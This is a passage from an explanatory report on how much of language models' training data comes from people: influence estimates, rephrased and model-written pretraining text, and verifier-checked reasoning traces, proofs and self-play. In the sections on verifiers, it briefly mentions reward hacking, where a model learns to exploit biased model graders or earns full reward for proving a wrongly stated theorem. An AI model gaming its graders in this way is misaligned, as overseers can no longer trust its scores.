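Even a relevant example may have less effect than its estimated influence implies. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), which compares deleting, upweighting and rewriting influential examples, cites several studies of language models in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the actual effects of removing or reweighting the data.

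### Interactions, order and borrowed credit

A better approximation would not solve every problem, because influence does not always divide neatly between sources. Suppose a model can learn to apologize either from human customer service chats or from generated ones. It scores 80 on a test of apologizing when trained on both collections, 78 with either one alone, and 40 with neither. Removing one collection lowers the score by only 2 points, so each has very little influence as measured by leave-out retraining, although together they account for 40 points.

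Human text and RL can also interact in the opposite way. Shen and colleagues note that nobody can yet train a language model by RL alone, because a model with random parameters almost never produces an answer worth rewarding. Suppose a model scores 40 with human text alone, 70 with human text followed by RL, and 0 with RL alone. Removing the human text lowers the score by 70 points and removing RL lowers it by 30, so the two losses add up to 100 points even though the full score is only 70. The formula in the table gives human text a share of 70%, but it counts RL's 30 points twice, because they disappear in both experiments.

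The chess results suggest that this dependence is also a matter of degree. Models pretrained on more human games gained more from each tenfold increase in RL computation, and the correlation between this gain and the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens was 0.84. Some of the apparent effect of RL is therefore due to pretraining on human games.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, offer one way to divide the credit. They average what each source adds across every possible order of adding the sources. In the last example, human text adds 40 points if it comes first and 70 if it comes second, for an average of 55. RL adds 0 if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, for an average of 15. The human share is therefore 55 of 70 points, or 79%. But the method requires a result for every combination of sources. Ten sources have 1,024 combinations, each of which would in principle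 need its own training run. Averaging over an order in which RL comes first is also somewhat artificial, since no developer would train a language model that way.

The order in which a model sees its data also matters. The usual formula treats a corpus as an unordered set of examples and assumes that training has converged, but a real model reads its data in sequence and stops before it converges. Olmo 3's gain in mathematics during mid-training may come partly from the content of the data and partly from their timing. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the examples with the most influence on a model so far are not necessarily the best ones to show it next. Other methods follow the training run and add up each example's effect at the steps where the model saw it. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) examines the sources of error in these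 methods.

The hardest problem in measuring the human share is how to credit a generator's own training data. Suppose that removing the human text from a student model's corpus lowers its score by 10 points and that removing a teacher's reasoning traces lowers it by 30. The human share of influence is then 25%. But the teacher learned to write those traces partly from human text. To account for this, a researcher would have to retrain the teacher without human text, have it write new traces and train the student on those. If the new traces were worthless, the human text would be necessary for all 40 points. The measured share therefore depends on how many generations of models the researcher is willing to retrain. Retraining them also requires access to every teacher's corpus, which most developers keep secret.

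### Choosing a unit

Unique tokens are the natural unit for copyright owners and for anyone estimating when human text will run out, because training on the same book twice adds no new text. Computation is the right unit for questions about money, chips and electricity, and it would also suit a rule that applied above a certain amount of training computation.

Counting the tokens a model trained on is the best measure of whose writing it practised imitating, but it weights all tokens equally, even though some provide more information than others. Each token of a human document gives the model a separate prediction to correct. In RL, a checker that marks a 10,000-token attempt right or wrong supplies at most one bit of information about the whole attempt. This is a reason to doubt that a model loses its human tendencies in proportion to the computation used for RL, especially since much of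 that computation goes to sampling, which doesn't change the model's parameters.

But a little information can change a model's behavior a lot. On the harder chess puzzles, Shen and colleagues found that RL sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three choices. It also sometimes strengthened wrong moves the model already preferred. On easy puzzles, it mostly reinforced correct moves that were already likely. So even when RL tokens are a small share of the total, the model may play or reason quite differently from how it did after learning from people.

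Whether a model keeps a human prior depends on what influenced its behaviour during training, which could differ from one behaviour to another. Its sense of humour might come from web pages and its method of debugging code from RL. Leave-out experiments on small models with fully known data are the most direct way to study this, but they have to test particular habits and values because no single percentage would cover them all. For frontier models, the best available substitute is to count the tokens trained on at each stage and report RL computation separately.

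## How models write pretraining text and how much of it helps

Generated pretraining text is usually generator-grounded, which means that its content comes only from the generating model and any source text in its prompt, with no proof checker or test suite to confirm that it is correct. The methods for producing it differ mainly in how much human text the prompt includes. A prompt for rephrasing includes a whole passage, while a prompt for writing a textbook may include only a topic.

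Suppose someone wrote on a web page, "so bees do this waggle dance and the longer they waggle the further away the flowers are". The table gives an invented example of what each method might produce from this sentence.

| Method | What the model might write |
|---|---|
| Rephrasing in encyclopedia style | "The duration of a honeybee's waggle dance increases with the distance to the flowers." |
| Questions and study notes | "One bee waggles for one second and another for three. Which found flowers farther away? The second." |
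| Guided rewriting | "A longer waggle means a longer flight to the flowers, and the angle of the dance gives the direction relative to the sun." |
| Textbook writing, from the topic "animal communication" | "Animals signal through sound, scent and movement. Exercise: give an example of each." |
| Writing a related document | "In my first summer as a beekeeper I spent whole afternoons in front of a glass-sided hive." |

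Rephrasing and question-writing use only the information in the sentence. Guided rewriting added the angle of the dance, which had to come from the model's earlier training. The textbook passage uses nothing from this page, and the beekeeper's story keeps little except the subject.

### Rephrasing a page

In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) described a method called Web Rephrase Augmented Pre-training, or WRAP. They gave Mistral-7B, a small open model, passages from C4, a noisy web corpus, and asked it to rewrite them in one of four styles: words a toddler would understand, English like Wikipedia's, terse and difficult prose, or questions and answers. They limited each passage to 300 tokens because the model tended to lose information from longer ones.

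To rephrase a whole page, the pipeline in *Rephrasing natural text data with different languages and quality levels* (2024) splits it at its line breaks, cuts any piece longer than 350 tokens at the end of a sentence, and joins short neighbouring pieces until they approach that limit. A model then rephrases each passage, and a program cleans the results and reassembles the page.

Maini and colleagues then mixed original and rephrased text one to one, so that the new model would still learn to cope with typos and bad grammar. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this mix averaged 49.4% on eight tests of general understanding, compared with 47.4% for one trained on the same C4 pages alone. Doubling the number of C4 pages instead did not help, giving an average of 47.3%. Training on the mix was about three times as fast as training on C4 alone.

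In *Recycling the Web*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) applied a more ambitious version, REWIRE, to pages that developers normally throw away using quality filters, which sometimes discard up to 99% of a web crawl. Llama 3.3 70B identified each page's purpose and what was needed to achieve it, then wrote a better version. The team kept the top 10% of these rewrites and added them to the top 10% of the original pages. About 82% of the added documents came from pages that the filter would have rejected.

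Compared with training on the filtered web pages alone, training on the mixture raised the average score on 22 tasks by 1.0 percentage point for a 1-billion-parameter model, 1.3 points at 3 billion and 2.5 points at 7 billion. The mixture did at least as well as filtered pages from a crawl twice the size. Unlike in WRAP, the model may fill gaps in the original. When a page was very short or a list of products, the rewrite was sometimes barely related to it.

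### Study notes, textbooks and related documents

Other prompts turn a page into something closer to study material. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) tests several, including prompts for questions of varying difficulty, a list of key facts, an FAQ, a table or a tutorial. The developers of the Chinese model Kimi K2 had mathematical documents rewritten as learning notes.

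Models write textbook-style text from a topic or keywords, without a source page to rewrite. For the early Phi models, Microsoft researchers chose thousands of topics and had a larger model write about them. Kang and colleagues built a similar collection by drawing keywords from web pages and asking Mistral-7B for chapters with definitions, worked examples and exercises. The chapters averaged about 450 tokens. Because the model supplies all the facts, its mistakes and gaps go straight into the corpus.

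*Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (SBP) replaces the prompt with training. It has three steps:

1. Convert every document in the corpus into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its subject matter, and pair documents whose vectors are close.
2. Take a model already pretrained on the corpus and train it further to predict the second document of each pair from the first. In symbols, this maximizes the sum of log p(d₂ | d₁).
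3. Give the resulting "synthesizer" a document from the corpus, and sample a new one that could plausibly have been its partner.

No stronger model is involved, so any gain has to come from the original corpus. But the generated documents can differ greatly from the originals. In one of the paper's examples, a forum post on San Diego coffeehouses complains that Café Lestat has good beans but average baristas. A document generated from it keeps the human writer's subject but not their opinion, calling the café's baristas amazing. Automated checks found factual errors in 15.1% of documents from a synthesizer trained on 10 billion tokens of text and in 8.7% from one trained on 50 billion, compared with 1.8% of real documents.

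Despite the errors, the generated text helped. The researchers gave a 3-billion-parameter model 10 billion tokens of human text and enough computation to train on 200 billion. Repeating the human text 20 times gave an average score of 47.7% on question-answering tests. Training on 75 billion generated tokens once and repeating the human text 12.5 times gave 50.0%. A model trained on 200 billion unique tokens of human text reached 53.2%, so SBP achieved 42% of the gain that came from replacing repeated text with new human text.

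Early in training, the SBP model performed worse than the one that only repeated human text. It moved ahead once further repetition stopped helping the other model. A generated document therefore seems to help less than a new human one but more than a twentieth pass over an old one. In the SBP run, people wrote 62.5% of the tokens the model trained on, but only 12% of the unique tokens.

### Why rewriting helps without new facts

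Rewriting helps partly because exact repetition becomes less useful after several passes. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) measured this with models of 23 to 361 million parameters. With two passes over the corpus, a repeated token was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 times as much as a new one. With eight passes, the value fell to about 0.65 in long training runs (300 tokens per parameter) and to zero or below in short ones (5 tokens per parameter). A model that has nearly memorized a page has little left to learn from its wording, but a rewritten page makes it predict the same fact in different words.

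The report *Kimi K2* (2025) compares rephrasing with repetition. The team continued training an early version of the model on encyclopedia text in three ways, then tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Training text | Passes | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 23.8% |
| One rephrased version | 10 | 27.4% |
| Ten rephrased versions | 1 | 28.9% |

The model was trained on each fact roughly ten times in every case, so the 5-point gain came from the rewriting. A single rephrased version repeated ten times produced about 70% of that gain, so variety can't be the whole explanation and may not even be the larger part. The team rephrased each of its big knowledge collections at most twice.

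Rewritten text may also be denser. *BeyondWeb* (2025), a study by the data-curation company DatologyAI, prompted a model with 8 billion parameters only to summarize web pages. A small model trained on the pages and their summaries averaged about 47% on 14 tests, while one trained twice on the pages alone averaged 45.5%. Textbooks and stories from Cosmopedia, an open collection written by a much larger model, worked about as well as the summaries. Much of the benefit of generated textbooks may therefore come from condensing what is already on the web.

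However, denser text can leave things out. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), Wikipedia-style rephrasings averaged 708 tokens, 43% fewer than the originals' 1,243. Some of what was removed was presumably padding, but the researchers also capped the output at 1,024 tokens, which would have shortened the rephrasings of long documents.

The format of training text also matters, especially when it matches the test's format. People mostly use language models in conversation, but DatologyAI estimated that less than 4% of web text is conversational. When the company raised the share of human-written conversations and FAQs to 20%, accuracy rose only from 43.2% to 44.0%, and going to 50% added almost nothing. Nguyen and colleagues found that question-and-answer data raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing gets 25%,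 from 25.1% to 38.0%. The model's average on the 22 other tasks barely changed, from 36.2% to 36.3%, so the MMLU gain does not show a gain in general ability.

Stronger generators mostly don't write much better training text, which suggests that rewriting doesn't help mainly by distilling the generator's own knowledge into the data. In DatologyAI's tests, data from generators with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters gave scores of 47.3%, 48.8% and 49.2%. Among four generators from different developers, OLMo 2 7B had the lowest test scores but wrote the most useful data. Kang and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rephrased text better than the 3-billion version, but that the 70-billion version was no better than the 8-billion one and sometimes worse.

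DatologyAI's full method combines many formats and starts from carefully selected pages. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 40% BeyondWeb and 60% RedPajama, a lightly filtered web corpus, needed 23.2 billion tokens to match one trained on 180 billion tokens of RedPajama alone. The company bases its claim of 7.7 times faster training on this result. Training was 2.7 times faster than with NVIDIA's rephrased data. The smaller figure is the better guide to the rephrasing method, because NVIDIA also started from good pages. Both figures leave out the computation spent on rephrasing, and DatologyAI sells this service.

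### How much generated text is best

Kang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, training more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They used Mistral-7B to turn unfiltered web pages into encyclopedia-style text, questions and answers, or textbooks. For each kind of text, they trained models on data that was 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% generated and measured the models' loss on human-written text from a range of sources.

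When a third of the corpus was rephrased text, models reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than on web pages alone, at least with larger amounts of data. Training only on rephrased text was no faster than training on web pages. Training only on model-written textbooks was clearly worse, and a mixture with two thirds textbooks was still worse than web pages alone. A mixture with one third textbooks helped, but only after about 20 billion tokens.

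A finer search with about 400 of the models found that the best share of encyclopedia-style text was around 30%. The best share of questions and answers fell from about 50% towards 30% as models and data grew, and the best share of textbooks was often below 5% in small runs. These figures are approximate because the search included 20% and 50% but nothing in between.

REWIRE's rewrites also did worse on their own. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 31.7% when trained only on rewritten text and 36.2% when trained on filtered web text. WRAP is the exception, as its model scored 49.4% with rephrased text alone, the same as with the mixture.

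The studies differ in ways that could account for this. WRAP was compared with noisy C4, which is easy to improve on, whereas REWIRE was compared with the best tenth of a web crawl. The measures also differ. Kang and colleagues tested how well a model predicts human writing, which contains many things that a polite rephrasing removes. Nguyen and colleagues found more distinct word pairs in web text than in any of the generated kinds they examined. Still, a narrower vocabulary can't explain everything, because in Kang and colleagues' study the mixtures beat ordinary web text even though its word frequencies were closest to those of the test text.

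Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, have since revised the 30% figure. They used only web pages collected before 2023, so that few models could have written the "human" side of the mixture. They also counted the cost of rewriting, which the earlier study treated as free. Their formula for the loss is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(R) + F(R, D, T),

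where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, R the rewritten fraction and T the supply of unique human tokens. The terms with N and D shrink as the model and corpus grow. E(R) is the loss that would remain however large both became, and F is a penalty that begins once the model has to repeat human text. The computation required is 6ND + 4N_r·R·D, where N_r is the size of the rewriter. The second part covers reading each original token and writing a new one, at 2 operations per parameter each. For a given budget, the researchers look for the N, D and R that give the lowest predicted loss.

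The computation needed for rewriting explains part of why the best fraction depends on scale. Having a 1.7-billion-parameter model rewrite 32% of the corpus takes 3.6 times as much computation as training a 100-million-parameter model on that corpus, but adds less than 2% to the computation for training a 22-billion-parameter model. The estimated best fraction for predicting general web text rose from under 10% at the smallest budget to 32% at the largest, 10²² operations. At the largest budget, the team also trained models with 0%, 50% and 100% rewritten text, and all three did worse than the model with 32%.

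The table compares the best mixtures in these studies.

| Study | Human text available | Measure | Best generated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Ample, unfiltered | Loss on human text | About 30%, encyclopedia style |
| Nguyen and colleagues, 3 billion parameters | Limited, heavily filtered | Average of 22 tasks | 40% |
| Roberts and colleagues, largest budget | Ample, educational pages | Loss on human text | 32% |
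| Roberts and colleagues, same pages | Ample, educational pages | Loss on mathematics and code answers | 100% |
| Roberts and colleagues, 3 billion parameters | 5 billion tokens | Loss on human text | 13% to 71%, rising with budget |

The 100% for mathematics and code comes from the same experiments as the 32%, so changing only the test can move the answer from one to the other. The rewriter had learned from specialized mathematics and code collections, while the human text in the mixture came from general educational web pages with much less of either, so the 100% doesn't mean that rewriting beats good human mathematics. In this case the rewriter probably did pass on knowledge that the source pages lacked. With a different set of web pages, rewriting still helped with general text, but by less.

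How much generated text helps also depends on how scarce human text is. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) measures scarcity as the ratio of available human text to the amount a developer's computing budget calls for. At a ratio of 10%, the developer can either train on all of its human text ten times or generate more text. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) gives one indication of how much to generate. It reports that the best share of documents generated with the SBP method was about 12.5% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 25% for a 6-billion-parameter one. But 25% was the highest share tested on the larger model, so the best share could be higher.

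Roberts and colleagues went further, limiting the human text to 5 billion tokens and using a rewriter of the same size as the final model, pretrained on the same text. The rewriter's only outside help was 1,000 example rewrites from a stronger model. For a 3-billion-parameter model with enough compute for three passes over the human text, the best tested share of rewritten text was 13%. With enough for 24 passes, it was 71%, although 47% was only about 1% worse. By the paper's compute formula, the 71% run trains on about 81 billion tokens, including almost five passes over the human text and 58 billion tokens of rewrites. People wrote 29% of that run's training text, counting repeats, and about 8% of its unique text.

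## Data checked by a verifier: reasoning traces, proofs and self-play

A verifier is a check outside the generator that accepts or rejects what the generator writes. Proof checkers, test suites and the rules of a game can all serve as verifiers. If a model answers "yes" to the question "Is 91 prime?", a program can factor 91 into 7 × 13 and reject the answer. Without such a check, the same error in a model-written textbook chapter would go into the corpus with the rest of the text.

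Model-generated data are verifier-grounded if developers keep or reward them because a verifier accepted them. Rephrased pages and generated textbooks are generator-grounded. A verifier can supply information that no person wrote down, such as whether a new proof is valid, so verifier-grounded data could in principle lead a model away from human ways of thinking as well as human wording.

### Sampling many attempts and keeping the good ones

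The simplest way to use a verifier is rejection sampling, which has three steps:

1. Give the model a problem and sample many attempts.
2. Run the verifier on each attempt and discard the ones it rejects.
3. Train the model on the accepted attempts, then repeat with the improved model.

Let p(y|x) be the probability that the model writes attempt y when given problem x, and let q be the fraction of attempts that the verifier accepts. Filtering sets the probability of every rejected attempt to zero and divides the probability of every accepted one by q:

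p(y | x, accepted) = p(y | x) / q

If the verifier accepts a fraction q of attempts, keeping only those makes each of them 1/q times as probable, a shift of −log₂ q bits. If it accepts 1 attempt in 64, the shift is log₂ 64 = 6 bits, enough to single out one of 64 equally likely options. If it accepts half, the shift is 1 bit.

This is consistent with the rule that a right-or-wrong mark supplies at most one bit on average. At an acceptance rate of 1 in 64, the average mark supplies about 0.12 bits, because nearly all marks are predictable rejections. Only an acceptance supplies the 6 bits, and getting one takes 64 attempts on average.

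Filtering does not change the relative probabilities of the accepted attempts. If a model was three times as likely to write a correct solution in English as in French, it still is after filtering. Human habits that don't affect acceptance should therefore survive this kind of training, at least if the model learns the filtered distribution exactly.

Habits that do affect acceptance can change quickly. Suppose a model double-checks its arithmetic in 10% of attempts, and the verifier accepts 1 in 16 attempts with a double-check but only 1 in 96 without. The overall rate is again 1 in 64, but 40% of the accepted attempts contain a double-check. If the model learns to double-check that often and nothing else changes, the next two rounds of filtering raise the figure to 80% and then 96%. The verifier doesn't test for double-checking itself, so filtering would just as readily strengthen a habit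 that no person has, provided that the model sometimes showed it and it made acceptance more likely.

### STaR and DeepSeek-R1

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used this loop to teach GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, to reason in words. The team started with 10 written explanations and 9,741 multiple-choice questions with answers but no explanations. One question in this style asks where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the correct answer is a grocery cart. GPT-J wrote an explanation and an answer for each question. The team kept the explanations that led to correct answers, trained the original GPT-J on them, and used the resulting model to write the next batch.

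Questions that the model always got wrong would otherwise never have entered the training data, so the team gave the model the right answer as a hint, asked for an explanation that led to it, and removed the hint from the training example. The final model answered 72.5% of CommonsenseQA questions correctly, compared with 60.0% for GPT-J trained to give answers without explanations and 73.0% for a model 30 times its size.

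*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model called R1-Zero that learned to reason without any example explanations after pretraining. For each question it wrote 16 attempts, and a program compared the final answers with a key or ran the code on test cases. The run lasted 10,400 steps of 512 attempts, or 5.3 million attempts in all. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high school students, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor. (Whether training of this kind adds abilities or only brings out existing ones is a separate question.)

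DeepSeek left out human explanations because it suspected they would keep the model from finding better ways to reason. R1-Zero's attempts grew longer during training, and at one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" more often as it rechecked its steps. We would expect this from the double-checking example. But human writers also say "wait" when they notice a mistake, so the habit itself may well have come from pretraining.

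R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, the version meant for users, human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's correct traces in a conversational style. A model then rewrote more traces in the same style, and people checked the results. R1 writes "I" more often than R1-Zero, which tended to use "we" or no pronoun. DeepSeek says that R1's vivid style mainly reflects the company's design choices and may lead users to trust the model too much. Because people introduced this style on purpose, R1's first-person musings are poor evidence that human habits survive RL.

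*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for each stage. AlpacaEval uses another model to judge answers to everyday requests.

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL directly on the base model | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| R1 Dev1 | Base model imitates the rewritten traces | 59.0% | 50.1% |
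| R1 Dev2 | Adds RL on reasoning problems | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| R1 Dev3 | Imitation of about 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1 | Adds RL on reasoning problems and general requests | 79.8% | 87.6% |

Training on a few thousand traces raised the base model's AIME score to 59.0%, still below R1-Zero's. Guo and colleagues attribute the gap to the small dataset, so it doesn't prove that a human style of reasoning is worse. The largest gain on AlpacaEval came in the last stage, when learned graders scored responses to general requests for helpfulness and safety.

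About 600,000 of the 800,000 examples are reasoning traces from rejection sampling. DeepSeek sampled several answers per question and kept only the correct ones, using its V3 model to compare an answer with the reference when a simple rule couldn't check the answer. It also discarded correct traces that mixed languages or had long paragraphs. The full set averages 5,355 tokens per example, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total, nearly all written by models.

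### Go with and without human games

In board games, a program can learn from a verifier without any human examples. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict human moves from about 30 million positions and then improved by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero, its 2017 successor, started with random moves and the rules of the game, and won all 100 games against the version that had played Lee. AlphaZero then used nearly the same method for Go, chess and shogi.

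Before each move, these programs searched possible continuations, and the network learned to choose the moves that the search favoured and to predict who would win. For comparison, DeepMind also trained a network on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but it played worse.

As Shen and colleagues noted, nobody can yet train a language model from random parameters by reinforcement learning (RL) alone, as AlphaZero was trained. In Go one side always wins, so the rules supply a useful signal from the first game, even between two random players. A language model with random parameters and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would write a particular 20-token answer about once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts. Filtering for that answer would be a shift of 332 bits, but no developer could sample long enough to see it once. Unlike AlphaZero's, a language model's RL therefore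 starts from a distribution that people shaped.

### Formal proofs

Proofs in ordinary prose are difficult to check, so DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, avoids this problem because users write theorems and proofs precisely enough for a program to check. The program accepts a proof only if every step follows.

*Seed-Prover* (2025), from the Chinese company ByteDance, describes a model trained with a reward of 1 when Lean accepted its proof and 0 otherwise. The model learned to prove intermediate results (lemmas) before the main theorem, so it could reuse them in later attempts. Together with a separate geometry system, it solved 5 of the 6 problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The geometry system's model learned from 230 million problems generated by a program. That program guided its search with statistics from more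 than 20 years of olympiad problems, so human taste in geometry still influenced which problems it produced.

*Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) let the model call Lean, search a library of theorems and run Python while it worked. Over more than 1,000 steps of RL, its success rate on the training problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%, while the average attempt shrank from about 28,000 tokens to 17,000. Training with a verifier therefore does not always lengthen reasoning, as it did for R1-Zero. The full system, in which several models work together, solved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, within nine hours.

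Lean checks only the proofs, so the theorems must come from another source. Seed-Prover 1.5 trained on statements from public datasets and from textbooks that ByteDance had translated into Lean. Lean also doesn't check that a formal statement means what the mathematician intended, so a model can earn full reward for proving the wrong theorem. ByteDance found significant translation errors in CombiBench, a published set of combinatorics problems, and dropped several faulty statements from its own selection of open problems.

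### Models that set their own tasks

If a verifier can check any answer, a model might also write the questions. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, tried this with code. One model plays two roles, a proposer that invents tasks and a solver that attempts them. Suppose the proposer writes a program that sorts a list and removes duplicates, along with the input [3, 1, 3]. Python runs the program and returns [1, 3], which gives three kinds of puzzle:

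- Deduction: given the program and the input, predict the output.
- Abduction: given the program and the output, find an input that produces it.
- Induction: given some inputs and outputs and a short description, write a program that also works on hidden examples.

Python rejects programs that crash, use risky packages or give different outputs on two runs. The solver earns a reward for a correct answer. The proposer earns 1 − s, where s is the solver's success rate, or nothing if the solver always succeeds or always fails. This favours tasks that the solver solves only occasionally.

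The team supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. A 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 that was already specialized in code improved its average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4, which was 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on human-curated problems. The Qwen model's mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although every training task was about code.

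"Zero data" refers only to this last stage of training. The Qwen model had already learned from a huge amount of human writing and code, and the results depended heavily on the starting model. Llama 3.1 8B rose 3.2 points to 19.2 with the same method, whereas training on human-made mathematics problems brought it to 20.5.

By 2026 researchers had extended the idea from short puzzles to long tasks. In *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026), a proposer explored a simulated environment, carried out a task and then described what it had done. The program saved the environment's final and intermediate states. A solver that saw only the description then had to reach the same final state, and earned partial credit for reaching the intermediate ones.

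With a right-or-wrong reward, a group of attempts that all fail is useless for RL. If each attempt has a 1-in-64 chance of success, every attempt fails in 78% of groups of 16. With partial credit, an attempt that completes three of four steps scores better than one that completes none. Explorer-Zero also rewards its proposer most for tasks that the solver completes half the time, rather than for tasks at the edge of the solver's ability.

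On AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, a 30-billion-parameter model trained this way completed 59.67% of tasks, compared with 62.65% when trained on human-written tasks. Self-generated tasks therefore worked nearly as well as human-written ones, but people still built the apps and wrote the rules for comparing states. AppWorld's data took five months of human work, according to its paper.

Liu and colleagues describe several related systems from the same period. R-Zero generates reasoning problems with one model and solves them with another, and SPADE generates whole environments. J-Zero uses a learned judge instead of a fixed rule, for open-ended tasks. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) trains a detector of false statements against a generator that learns to write them, in a field with no ready-made verifier. Most self-play research focuses on mathematics and code, which are easier to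 check.

Removing human-written tasks also narrows what a model practises. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) asked several models to invent 1,000 tasks each and estimated how many distinct kinds each set contained. Without examples, the estimate was 12.0 for DeepSeek-V4 and 11.1 for GPT-5.5, and different models favoured different subjects. With an existing set of 175 examples to draw on, the estimates reached up to 29.1. A model that sets its own tasks therefore seems to default to what is familiar from its pretraining.

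### How independent the verifiers are

The table ranks verifiers from least to most dependent on human judgement. It doesn't rank them by accuracy, since a careful human grader could be more reliable than a badly written test.

| Verifier | What it decides | What people (or models trained on human text) decide |
|---|---|---|
| Game rules | Who won | Which game to play |
| Proof checker | Whether each step follows | The theorems, and how to state them formally |
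| Unit tests written by people | Whether code gives the expected results | The tasks, and which behaviour to test |
| Answer key | Whether the final answer matches | The question and its correct answer |
| Model grading by rubric | Whether the response meets written criteria | The criteria, and how to interpret them |

In Absolute Zero, Python ranks near the proof checker because it computes the result of a program the model chose. Unit tests rank above answer keys because they accept any program that behaves correctly, including one no programmer would have thought of, whereas an answer key contains someone's answer to every question. The difference is small for arithmetic and larger for a multiple-choice question on medicine, where the key reflects current expert opinion.

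Some verifiers rely on both model-generated tests and existing solutions. DeepSeek collected 7,655 problems from two programming contest sites that don't publish their test cases, so it had a model write programs to generate tests. It then filtered the tests by running existing solutions from the sites, using correct solutions to remove invalid tests and incorrect ones to select tests that caught mistakes.

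*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on a general-purpose model with about 32 billion parameters, lists about 350,000 tasks for RL with verifiers. Only 15,000 of them (4%) clearly rely on a model as judge. But 135,000 (39%) are multiple-choice science questions that NVIDIA generated, along with their answers, from reference documents. A program can check whether the model's choice matches the answer key, but not whether the key is correct. These tasks are therefore verifier-grounded in form, with a generator-grounded answer key. NVIDIA also ran a separate stage of RL with a grader trained on human preferences.

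The graders at the bottom of the table have their own biases. Yu and colleagues tested nine models as graders on 150 examples in which length, formatting or a confident tone could mislead them. The models preferred the right response 36% to 54% of the time without a rubric and 64% to 84% of the time with one. The rubric clearly helps, but it still leaves plenty of errors for a model to exploit during long training. DeepSeek used its preference graders only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in R1's final stage, because longer use could teach the model to exploit them.

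People also influence the result through rewards unrelated to correctness. DeepSeek gave R1 extra reward for keeping its reasoning in one language because readers prefer it, even though this slightly lowered the model's performance. R1-Zero is therefore better evidence than R1 of how far a verifier alone can take a model from human habits.

### Right answers from faulty reasoning

Checking attempts against an answer key lets through any with the right final answer, even if the reasoning is nonsense. Zelikman and colleagues assumed that explanations leading to correct answers are better on average, but acknowledged that many poor ones pass the check when guesses are often right.

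The share of accepted traces with faulty reasoning depends on the number of possible answers. Suppose a model reasons soundly in 5% of its attempts at a hard question and guesses at random in the rest. Sound reasoning always gives the right answer. With four options, a verifier that checks only the answer accepts the 5% of attempts that are sound and another 23.75% that are lucky guesses, so 83% of the accepted traces are faulty. On AIME, where the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, lucky guesses would make up less than 2% of accepted traces. Real errors aren't random, however. A model may remember a well-known answer or make two mistakes that cancel out, and a larger range of answers doesn't prevent either.

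Such a trace is still verifier-grounded because a verifier accepted it, but the verifier checked only its answer, so the reasoning is generator-grounded. It therefore makes more sense to apply the distinction to each claim in a trace than to the whole trace. Lean checks every formal step of a proof, but not the English notes the model wrote while looking for it. A student model trained on the full trace learns to imitate those notes too.

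### Copying a teacher's verified traces

Distillation makes the classification harder, because the student trains on verified attempts that another model wrote. For Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA took 580,000 theorems from online mathematics forums. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B turned them into 550,000 Lean statements, and a specialized prover made up to four attempts at each, with eight rounds of correction. This produced 920,000 traces with proofs that Lean accepted, and NVIDIA kept 300,000 of them for training. In a typical example, a person posed the theorem, one model wrote the formal statement, another wrote the reasoning and the proof, and Lean checked the proof.

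The rejection sampling formula shows how little of this a student learns from the verifier. If a verifier accepts half of a teacher's traces, filtering shifts the teacher's distribution by 1 bit. R1's mathematics examples averaged 6,094 tokens. If a student's loss on them were 0.1 bits per token higher than the teacher's, the gap over an average trace would be about 600 bits. Training on the traces pushes the student to close that gap by adopting the teacher's vocabulary, order of steps and habits of checking, whether or not these contributed to the correct answer.

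A model that learns from its own accepted attempts has no teacher to imitate, so it changes mainly through the verifier's selection. Both its dataset and a distilled one would be labelled "verified", but the distilled one mostly teaches a model to imitate its teacher. Like the Olmo 3 team, NVIDIA removed traces with a political slant, which it found by searching for phrases such as "our party". Neither Lean nor an answer key would have rejected those traces, since they check only whether a proof or answer is correct.

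## Is generated text only a compressed copy of human text?

A student that copies a teacher's traces learns mostly from the teacher, and the teacher learned a great deal of what it knows from people. It is tempting to conclude that generated text is just human text in condensed form, with some of the content lost on the way. The argument has three premises:

1. Everything a generator knows about the world, it learned from human text.
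2. When it writes, it draws on that knowledge and nothing else.
3. Processing can't add information about the world.

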